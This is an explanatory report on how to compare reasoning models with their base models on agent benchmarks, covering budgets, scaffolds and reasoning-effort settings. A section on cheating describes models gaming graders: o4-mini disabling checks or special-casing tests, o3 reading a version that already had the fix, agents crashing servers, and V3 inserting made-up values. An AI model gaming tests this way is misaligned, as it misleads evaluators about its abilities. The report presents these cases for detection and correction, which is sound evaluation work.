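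These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. They also describe the ranking of a whole group of models. Two models with very different capabilities will usually keep their order even on an unreliable test, but a base model and its reasoning-trained version may be close in capability. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds when the goal is to compare the models themselves.

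### Equal tokens and equal steps

An evaluator who runs both models in the same scaffold still has to decide when to stop each run. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and a step limit caps how many actions it may take. The choice between these limits matters a great deal when one model thinks at length before it acts, but makes little difference when both write about the same amount at each step.

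Suppose the base model writes 500 tokens per step and the reasoning model writes 4,000, most of it thinking. With a limit of 200,000 tokens each, the base model gets 400 steps and the reasoning model gets 50. With a limit of 50 steps each, the base model writes only 25,000 tokens, an eighth of what the reasoning model writes.

Giving both models the same number of tokens tests which one makes better use of the same amount of text. The base model can use its tokens to try things out, and it may find by trial and error what the reasoning model works out in advance. Giving both models the same number of steps tests which one does more with the same number of actions. This comparison is better when actions are slow, expensive or risky, such as when an attacker might be noticed after a few failed logins. A reasoning model could be ahead with equal steps and behind with equal tokens, and both results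 would be correct.

Evaluators could also allow both models equal time or equal money, and this choice can again change which model is favoured. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 with SeeAct and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse, but the agents' scores differed by only two percentage points.

Step limits are also a poor guide to token use. Public evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro have allowed between 50 and 250 steps. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these limits correspond to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, or roughly 34 times as many tokens for five times as many steps. One likely reason is that an agent rereads its growing history at every step.

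An evaluator can run both models with generous limits and record how many tokens and steps each run has used when it succeeds. They can then calculate what share of the runs would have succeeded within any smaller token or step budget, so they don't have to choose a single limit in advance. The result is only approximate if the scaffold tells the agent how much of its budget is left, because the agent may work differently when little remains.

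### AISI's experiments with large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure how much capability goes undetected under the usual limits. They tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks. All six models used the same simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. When a model's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct, which is more generous than allowing the usual single attempt.

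The table gives the average gain in score from the usual token budget, or the top of its range, to the largest one tested:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
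| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro look small mainly because the starting budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that performance on both rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, which is small. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On FrontierMath, the variation in gain between models was almost as large as the average gain, and 12 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

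The effect was larger in cybersecurity. In AISI's set of 71 short hacking challenges, about 8% were solved only after an agent had used at least 10 million tokens. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on these challenges rose from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, a far larger increase than most evaluators would expect from a single round of further training.

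A fixed token limit shortens the measured horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. Across its own tasks and METR's, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run rise roughly in proportion to the time the task takes people. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that would distinguish two strong models.

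Newer models also tended to gain more from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at higher budgets. A small shared budget would have made the generations look more alike than they are. Evaluators therefore have good reason to compare a reasoning model with its base model across a wide range of budgets. The experiment doesn't show that a reasoning model gains more from a large budget than its base model does, though, because all six models used high reasoning effort.

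Other researchers disagree about how long the improvement lasts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains eventually shrank. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued in longer runs for ten leading models. Unlike AISI's scaffold, the one in that experiment didn't compress the agent's history. Without compression, an agent's context may fill up before its token budget runs out, so the plateau may partly be due to the scaffold.

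Published scores are a poor substitute for running both models, because developers and leaderboards rarely report the budget a model was given. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of results on their five benchmarks and found no token budget in 42 and no step limit in 57. If the base model's score comes from one such source and the reasoning model's from another, nobody can tell how much of the gap in scores comes from different limits.

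### CAISI's settings for DeepSeek V4

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) documented its choices more fully when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI wanted to know how far this open model was behind leading American ones, so it didn't test a base model, but it faced the same problem of making different models comparable.

CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the maximum amount of thinking. It also kept the model's earlier reasoning in context. Without that reasoning, a model may have to work out the same plan again at each step of a long task. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That check would probably reveal a damaged copy of the model or a wrong setting, but it couldn't show whether the scaffold suited the model,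 since the questions need no tools.

For agent tasks, CAISI gave every model it compared the same scaffold and token budgets. The scaffold was the standard agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. The budget on SWE-bench Verified was 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task, with some kinds of token counting for more than others. The budget was 1 million on two of CAISI's own tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, which consists of hacking challenges, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

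| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time. CAISI's tests included private ones that DeepSeek had not used, which could explain much of the disagreement, but the set-up may also have contributed. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. If these choices lowered every model's score by the same amount, the comparison is still fair. But a model that thinks at great length could lose more than the others under a limit of 500,000 tokens, and CAISI would have to repeat the tests with a larger budget to find out.

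### Cheating, faulty scaffolds and altered models

Some runs must be discarded or corrected before they can count as evidence about either model, because an agent can get a task right without having the ability the task is meant to test. Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives the answer away, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

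CAISI searched its old test records for both. It gave several language models the full transcript of each run and the intended solution, asked them to flag suspicious behaviour, and had people check the successful cases. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI reviewed one run by each of five models on 498 tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five by disabling checks in the code or adding special handling for the test cases. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the software's history, but CAISI found no case of it seeing the fix it was supposed to write.

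That makes seven cases in almost 2,500 runs, which is too few to matter for most purposes, but o4-mini's five successes add a percentage point to its score. If its base model had never done the same, one point of the measured gain would have come from cheating. The problem was bigger on CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software flaw. At least 4.8% of CAISI's runs there succeeded only because the agent had crashed the server in some other way, for instance by flooding it with random data. These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers can miss cases.

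Cheating may also favour the more capable model in a comparison. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly. They found that more capable models generally cheated more. In CAISI's records for Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding answers online. This happened in only four runs, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

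Removing an invalid success doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task legitimately. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and leaving the task out changes the test. The safest course is to close the loophole and run both models on that task again. If rerunning is too expensive, the evaluator can calculate the gain with the success counted as a failure and again with the task left out, then report the range.

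Faults in the scaffold usually make a model look worse than it is. For example, if an online service refuses a request because the evaluator has sent too many, a scaffold that doesn't retry will record a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a fault that affected only reasoning models. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so those scaffolds failed with the new models until someone rewrote them, though they would still have run with an older model.

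A fault can also raise scores. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer service, gave the model worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak by analysing the transcripts, after they had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they discarded all of the results.

The unannounced model changes that Kapoor and colleagues found can also spoil a comparison. On the day DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the original's name. Anyone who tested V3 and R1 through that service afterwards was comparing V3 with a later model that had received more training. An evaluator who can't run the published weights can at least repeat a few of the first tasks at the end and check whether the success rate has changed.

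## Two early pairs tested as agents

In 2024 and 2025, outside evaluators could compare two families of reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. OpenAI released its o1 models a few months after GPT-4o, and DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as V3. The results are mainly of historical interest, because all of these models are now well behind the leading ones and developers have since changed how they train reasoning models. But they still show that a large gain on exam questions may not carry over to agent tasks, and that the result can depend heavily on which versions and scaffolds are tested. None of the figures here come from METR's separate reports on o1-preview and DeepSeek's models.

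### Where o1 improved on earlier models

Soon after OpenAI released o1, Benedikt Stroebl, one of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, collected comparisons with earlier models on a web page called *Reasoning Model Evaluations*. The o1 models usually did much better on questions with short answers. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), the first-attempt success rate rose from 11.2% with GPT-4 to 33.9% with an o1 model. On four question sets from a Japanese radiography certification exam, GPT-4o scored between 57.5% and 70%, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, between 71.1% and 86.5%.

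The extra text that o1 writes doesn't seem to fully explain its advantage over GPT-4o. Epoch AI used two methods to make GPT-4o spend more tokens on graduate-level science questions. Both methods raised its score, but it still did much worse than o1-preview with the same amount of inference compute.

Results from one planning test suggest that o1 may have trouble with longer tasks. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, o1 solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.6% of larger ones that needed longer plans. It recognised 27% of the unsolvable problems and produced a plan for 54% of them. The test didn't involve tools, but agents also have to make long plans and notice when a task can't be done.

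The results on agent tasks were much weaker. *Reasoning Model Evaluations* has 20 entries, and Stroebl marked six of them "No Improvement". Three of those six are agent tests:

- On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, o1-mini scored 37% and GPT-4o scored 35% in a standard scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic, scored 58%.
- On Cybench, which consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, o1-preview showed no significant improvement. The entry has no figures in its text.
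- On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, o1-mini scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8%.

Of the three results, the GAIA result comes closest to testing what reasoning training adds, but it still isn't a close test. o1-mini is a small, cheap member of the o1 family, and its base model was presumably smaller than GPT-4o. If so, o1-mini may have improved a great deal on its own base model just to match GPT-4o. The test is also too small to measure a two-point gap. If Stroebl's team used GAIA's 165 public questions, two points are about three questions, and chance alone would typically move the difference by about five points.

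The CORE-Bench entry is even less useful for this purpose. It compares a small OpenAI model with a larger Anthropic one and has no score for GPT-4o, so it can't show whether o1-mini was better or worse than any model it might have come from.

Some of the applied results were positive. Cognition Labs tested the o1 models in Devin, its software engineering agent, on an internal set of realistic tasks in large codebases. It reported that they were better at backtracking and at finding the root cause of a problem instead of treating the symptoms. But Cognition sells Devin and designed the test, and *Reasoning Model Evaluations* summarises the findings without scores. Researchers at the Turing Institute found that o1-preview solved 64.7% of a set of software exploitation challenges, more than any other model they tried. That is hard to reconcile with the Cybench result unless the gain depends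 a lot on the type of hacking task or on the set-up.

Stroebl warns that the evidence he collected is biased, because researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect an improvement and may be less likely to report negative results. The entries give this some support, since 12 of the 20 are labelled "Improvement" and six of those come from OpenAI's or DeepSeek's own evaluations. If the bias applies to agent tests too, some failures to improve probably went unreported.

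### GPT-4o and o1 on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues found a much larger difference. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9 minutes and o1's was 39 minutes, about 4.3 times as long. Even if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the ratio would be uncertain only by a factor of about 2.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The success rates also rose steadily from GPT-4o to o1-preview to o1. The table includes the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison:

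| Model | Scaffold | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Modular | 30% | 0% |
| o1-preview | Duet | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Modular | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | Triframe | 54% | 7% |

All four models scored between 98% and 100% on METR's single-step tasks, so the difference appeared only on tasks that needed a series of actions.

Unfortunately, each OpenAI model in the table ran in a different scaffold. Kwa and colleagues at METR used Modular for most models. It is a basic scaffold in which the model proposes one command, the scaffold runs it, and the model reads the result. They gave o1-preview and o1 other scaffolds because these models, despite excellent exam results, seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and "generally acting as an agent".

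Triframe, the scaffold for o1, does more work at every step. The model writes a plan, then six commands, three based on the plan and three not based on it. It scores each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR's engineers also spent two to three weeks improving o1's performance. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only other model they worked on as much. GPT-4o ran in the shared scaffold with minor changes at most.

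Without runs of GPT-4o in Triframe and o1 in Modular, nobody can say how much of the fourfold gap comes from the models. METR's reason for switching scaffolds suggests that o1 would have done worse in Modular. GPT-4o might have done better if it could have chosen among six commands at each step. Its token limit probably didn't hold it back, since most of the models stopped improving well before reaching theirs.

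Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results make it even harder to attribute the gap to reasoning training. Its October 2024 version had a horizon of 29 minutes, more than three times that of GPT-4o in the same basic scaffold. It also slightly outscored o1-preview on HCAST and beat o1 on RE-Bench. The horizon of o1 was only about 35% longer than Claude's, a difference well within the noise. A developer could evidently achieve most of o1's gain over GPT-4o on these tasks without releasing a separate reasoning model, though Anthropic may have used some of the same training methods.

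Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from other people's published results on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes and o1's was 51 minutes, a ratio of 8.6. This ratio is probably too high, because the task lengths were estimates and those for the easiest tasks were far too short. When METR had people do four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks are longer than estimated, the weaker model's horizon is too short and the gap between the models looks larger than it is.

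A small test on METR's own code gives a better sense of what the gain meant in practice. METR took five real problems from one of its code repositories, split one in two, and gave GPT-4o and o1 at least five attempts at each of the six. The staff who maintained the code graded every solution by hand, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (acceptable as is). On two problems that had each taken the staff about five minutes, o1 averaged 0.88 and 0.85, while GPT-4o averaged 0.35 and 0. On the other four, neither model averaged more than 0.02.

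One of those four was also a five-minute job that only required writing simple comments in ten files. No model completed it in about 30 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one of the two problems o1 had solved on every attempt, averaged 0.45 on the other and failed the remaining four. The test is tiny, but its results fit a pattern in which o1 could reliably finish a few small jobs that GPT-4o usually couldn't, and was no better at the rest.

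The transcripts contain some examples of what had changed. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by sending each line to the file in a separate command, while o1-preview edited files on the same task without trouble. On another task, which asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones. o1-preview was better at using tools in the first example and at understanding the question in the second. Either kind of improvement can turn a failed run into a success, and the horizon alone doesn't show which kind occurred.

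Differences in model and scaffold make the disagreement between these results and those for GAIA and Cybench less surprising. The GAIA test used o1-mini, while METR's 39-minute horizon is for the full o1. Stroebl's team also used a standard scaffold for GAIA, whereas METR had found that the o1 models needed a different one. An evaluator who tested o1-preview in a standard scaffold could easily have concluded that it had gained no autonomous capability over its base model.

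### DeepSeek V3 and R1 on nine benchmarks

DeepSeek's models should allow a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek has disclosed how it made them. It trained R1 from V3-Base in four stages: fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, fine-tuning on broader material, and more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek also made the original V3 from V3-Base, by training it to follow instructions, but that training included some reasoning data.

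Kapoor and colleagues tested both models on all nine of their benchmarks, but not the original siblings. Their V3 is always the version from March 2025, an update that DeepSeek released two months after R1. Their R1 is usually the original from January 2025, but in four runs it is the May update, R1-0528. Every difference in the table below therefore includes the effect of at least one later round of training. The number after each benchmark is the number of tasks, and differences are in percentage points:

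| Benchmark | Scaffold | R1 version | V3 | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research), 45 | CORE-Agent | January | 17.8% | 6.7% | −11.1 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | January | 8.9% | 2.2% | −6.7 |
| GAIA (search and reasoning), 165 | Open Deep Research | January | 28.5% | 24.9% | −3.6 |
| GAIA | Generalist | January | 36.4% | 30.3% | −6.1 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites), 300 | BrowserUse | January | 32.3% | 25.3% | −7.0 |
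| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis), 102 | Self-Debug | January | 15.7% | 23.5% | +7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing bugs), 50 | SWE-Agent | January | 24.0% | 0.0% | −24.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Generalist | January | 10.0% | 6.0% | −4.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service), 50 | Generalist | January | 18.0% | 10.0% | −8.0 |
| USACO (contest programming), 307 | Episodic + Semantic | January | 39.1% | 38.1% | −1.0 |
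| AssistantBench (errands on the web), 33 | BrowserUse | May | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | May | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming), 65 | Zero-shot (no tools) | May | 3.1% | 0.0% | −3.1 |
| SciCode | Tool calling | May | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The original R1 did worse than V3 in nine of ten comparisons, despite its large gains in mathematics. Across all ten, V3 succeeded on about 378 of 1,279 tasks (30%) and R1 on about 320 (25%).

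Most of the individual differences are too small to mean much. On TAU-bench, for example, V3 solved nine tasks and R1 solved five. On CORE-Bench Hard with the specialised scaffold, V3 solved eight and R1 solved three. These scores mostly come from single runs, and where Kapoor and colleagues ran an agent more than once, their tables list its best result. The nine negative differences also aren't independent, since three of the benchmarks appear twice with the same tasks.

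A few of V3's successes may also have come from shortcuts. When a paper's script produced errors in one CORE-Bench run, V3 edited the file to insert made-up values. With totals as low as eight and three, even two or three successes gained this way would noticeably change the result.

The largest gap is on SWE-bench Verified Mini with SWE-Agent, where V3 solved 12 of the 50 tasks and R1 solved none. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, all 12 tasks that only one of them solved would go to the same model about once in 2,000 tests.

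But the cost of those runs suggests that the problem was something other than R1's ability. R1's 50 attempts cost $4.16 in total. Kapoor and colleagues list a price for R1 of at least $3 per million tokens, so it used fewer than 28,000 tokens per task. V3 used about 188,000 tokens per task in the same scaffold. In the generalist scaffold, R1 used at least 400,000 per task and solved three tasks. R1's runs in SWE-Agent seem to have ended soon after they began, perhaps because the scaffold couldn't handle the format of R1's replies.

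DeepSeek's own tests on the full SWE-bench Verified support this reading. The company used Agentless, a framework in which a fixed program decides the order of the steps and the model fills in each one, and reported that R1 was not much better than V3. Since R1 fixed bugs about as well as V3 in Agentless but fixed none in SWE-Agent, it probably had trouble working in SWE-Agent. That is a weakness for anyone who wants to use the two together, but it doesn't mean that reasoning training removed R1's ability to fix bugs.

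Without that row, R1 is still behind in eight of the remaining nine. This may be because R1's training involved very little practice with tools. ScienceAgentBench, the one benchmark where the original R1 did better, fits this explanation. In its Self-Debug scaffold, the model writes a program to analyse data, then revises it if it fails. This is more like answering a hard question with a few corrections than navigating an unfamiliar website.

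On USACO, V3 solved about 120 of the 307 problems and R1 about 117, even though reasoning training should help with contest programming and the o1 models had done far better than GPT-4 on it. The March update may have made V3 much better at such problems, or V3 may have benefited more than R1 from the scaffold, which retrieves relevant material and past solutions from a memory. Testing the original V3 in the same scaffold would show whether the update matters.

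The May version of R1 did at least as well as V3 in three of its four comparisons, but these involve very few tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard with the generalist scaffold, the January version of R1 solved one task and the May version solved four, the same number as V3. The May version's lead on AssistantBench comes from 33 tasks scored with partial credit. Averaging all 14 rows of the table without checking the versions would mix in these later results and make the original R1 look better than it was.

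### Accuracy and cost

Kapoor and colleagues report that R1 was the only model they tested that did not reach the frontier of accuracy against cost on any of the nine benchmarks. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, achieves higher accuracy at the same cost. A model can miss the frontier just because it is expensive, so this result does not prove that R1 was the least accurate model.

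On ScienceAgentBench, R1 scored 23.5% at a cost of $18.24, and V3 scored 15.7% at a cost of $2.09. R1 wasn't on the frontier of accuracy and cost, because OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.4% for $3.95. On USACO, V3 was on the frontier with 39.1% for $12, while R1 scored a point lower and cost $80.

Part of that difference came from the hosting company's prices. R1 cost $3 per million input tokens and $7 per million output tokens, while V3 cost $1.25 per million for both. Such prices can change quickly (OpenAI had cut o3's by 80%), so a model can join or leave the frontier without any change in what it can do. An evaluator judging autonomous capability should compare the accuracy scores directly, and use the costs to find out how much computing each model needed or, as with SWE-Agent, to spot runs that ended too early.

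### Later comparisons

Newer models from the same two companies have given mixed results. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which solved nine of the 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks with the specialised scaffold, one more than the March version of V3. OpenAI's nearest later equivalent to GPT-4o and o1 is the pair GPT-4.1 and o3, because the company released both in April 2025 and only o3 is a reasoning model, though neither is known to be the base of the other.

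Kapoor and colleagues tested both GPT-4.1 and o3 in 14 combinations of benchmark and scaffold. The reasoning model, o3, scored higher in eight, lower in five and the same in one. On Online Mind2Web, which model scored higher depended on the scaffold, with o3 nearly nine points ahead in SeeAct and about seven points behind in BrowserUse. On GAIA, o3 scored 32.7% and GPT-4.1 50.3%. But o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released alongside o3, scored at least 47.9% in the same scaffold, so a fault in the set-up may have lowered o3's score.

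On METR's tasks, o3 did far better than o1, with a horizon of 110 minutes and a 40% success rate on the RE-Bench research problems, up from 7%. Both are reasoning models, so adding reasoning training for the first time can't explain the jump. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row, which could explain why horizons grew faster from 2024. They weren't sure whether this would keep speeding up progress or was a one-time boost from the easiest improvements.

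Clean pairs have also become harder to find. Several developers now offer reasoning as a setting within one model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead of releasing a separate reasoning model. Outsiders can then often compare only the same weights at different levels of reasoning effort.

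## Changing the reasoning effort of a single model

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before each answer or action. Developers who offer it usually provide named levels, such as low, medium, high and max, and many also let users turn thinking off. An evaluator can therefore run the same agent once with little or no thinking and again with a lot. The weights, tasks, tools and scaffold stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the setting. This avoids the main problem with comparing pairs such as V3 and R1, which is that several rounds of training separate the two models.

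The difference between a model's scores with thinking on and off can be smaller or larger than its gain over the base model, because the effects of reasoning training remain in the weights when thinking is off. Suppose a base model completes 40% of a set of agent tasks, and its reasoning-trained version completes 50% with thinking on, a gain of ten points. If the training also taught habits that help without thinking, such as reading error messages closely, the new model might complete 47% with thinking off, and the evaluator would measure a difference of only three points. But if the developer trained the model almost entirely with thinking on, its score without thinking might have fallen to 35%, and the evaluator would measure a difference of 15 points.

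Developers also train models to respond to the effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that went over a token budget. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. A model's behavior at low effort is therefore partly a result of training, and "high" in one model may mean a very different amount of thinking from "high" in another.

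### Thirty-six comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking off and with thinking set to high, and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. Across the different benchmarks and scaffolds, this gave 36 comparisons. The higher setting scored better in 15 and the same or worse in 21.

The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time if effort made no difference.

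The result is also hard to distinguish from what a small real gain would produce. Suppose more thinking raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 33%, and the evaluator runs it once at each setting on 50 tasks. The higher setting would fail to score better in about 15 of 36 such comparisons. That is not far below 21, and the difference is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because comparisons that share a model or a benchmark aren't independent.

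The "high" setting for the Claude models was also quite low. It allowed 4,096 tokens of thinking, the default in the software that Kapoor and colleagues used to connect to the models. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output for a single answer to a mathematics problem. The leaderboard results therefore show that a modest amount of thinking did not reliably help these agents, but we can infer little from them about the effect of more thinking.

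### Bigger gains on exams than on agent tasks

Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models over a wider range of settings. Each model took two exams, including the 2026 edition of the mathematics contest used to test R1, with ten attempts at each of the contest's 30 problems. For the agent tests, each model attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro once at every setting. The table's SWE-Bench Pro results come from a corrected version that makes it harder for agents to look up the answers.

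Seven of the eight models can run with thinking off. The table gives their success rates with thinking off and at the highest setting tested:

| Model | Mathematics contest | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% → 96.7% | 39.3% → 70.8% | 40.9% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% → 97.0% | 60.7% → 74.2% | 52.3% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% → 99.7% | 66.3% → 82.0% | 43.2% → 59.1% |
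| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% → 97.3% | 75.3% → 75.3% | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% → 90.7% | 58.4% → 71.9% | 50.0% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 25.7% → 94.3% | 42.7% → 37.1% | 43.2% → 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% → 95.3% | 65.2% → 69.7% | 56.8% → 72.7% |

On average, thinking added about 52 points on the mathematics contest, 10 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-Bench Pro. Individual scores on the two agent tests are uncertain by roughly ten points or more in each direction, so a change of a few points for one model means little. But the gap between the gain on the contest and the gains on the agent tests is far too large to be chance.

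One likely reason is that an agent with thinking off can still work things out by trying something and seeing what happens, which a model answering a mathematics problem in a single reply without tools cannot do. Sun and colleagues found that on agent tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 on low.

The limits on each run may also have lowered scores at the higher settings. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a fixed time, and Sun and colleagues counted any SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 as a failure, even if the solution was correct. An agent that thinks at length reaches these limits sooner, just as it would reach a tight token budget sooner.

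The measured gain from more reasoning effort can depend as much on the lower setting as on the higher one. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.3% with thinking off, 57.3% on low and 75.3% at the top setting. The gain at the top setting is therefore 18 points when measured from low, but zero when measured from thinking off. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash also did worse on low than with thinking off. The 36 comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard use both starting points, with thinking off for the Claude models and low for o4-mini.

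### Which part of a task benefits

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what extra thinking does. An agent receives the source code of a real program and has to construct an input that makes the program take one particular branch deep in its code. Researchers use the same skill to find security flaws, because many of them lie in code that ordinary inputs never reach. The agent must first get the program to run the function containing the branch, then satisfy the branch's condition.

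Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 at three effort levels on 60 of these tasks, once with a checking tool that reported how close each input came to the target and once without it. They used Claude Code as the scaffold throughout.

| Effort | Reached the function, with feedback | Succeeded, with feedback | Reached the function, no feedback | Succeeded, no feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 47 | 15 (25.0%) | 34 | 4 (6.7%) |
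| Medium | 50 | 17 (28.3%) | 33 | 2 (3.3%) |
| High | 46 | 23 (38.3%) | 37 | 11 (18.3%) |

More thinking barely changed how often the agent reached the right function, but it did increase how often the agent then satisfied the condition. That rate rose from 32% on low effort to 50% on high with feedback, and from 12% to 30% without it. This makes sense if satisfying the condition depends mostly on careful deduction, while finding a route through the program depends more on reading files and trying inputs. A test made up mainly of finding routes would show a smaller gain from the same increase in effort.

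Going from low to high reasoning effort added about 13 points with feedback and 12 without it, so these results don't support the idea that extra thinking helps most when an agent can check its ideas. Giving this model a tool to test inputs made a bigger difference than raising its effort, adding 18 points at low effort.

The experiment is small, with one run per task at each setting. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 15 and 23 successes about one time in nine. Shi and colleagues also ran GLM-5.1 at its default effort in their main experiment, and it succeeded 14 times with feedback and once without. If the default is close to low or medium, those results fit the table well. If it is the same as high, then the same setting produced 14 successes in one experiment and 23 in another, and the apparent benefit of high effort could be entirely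 due to chance.

### Gains near the top of the scale

The most consistent gains come from robot control. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose AI models on 120 tasks in which the model controls a simulated robot arm by writing code, looking at the camera images and deciding what to do next. Each model was run at a lower and a higher reasoning effort, and all 13 did better at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 17.2 points, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14.6 and Gemini 4 Argon gained 2.3.

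This form of robot control may benefit more than most tasks from extra thinking, because the agent has to work out positions, angles and the order of movements, and the objects mostly stay still while it thinks. Bagherieh and colleagues point out that a moving target or a slipping object might need a response before the model has finished its turn. In those cases, more thinking could lower the success rate.

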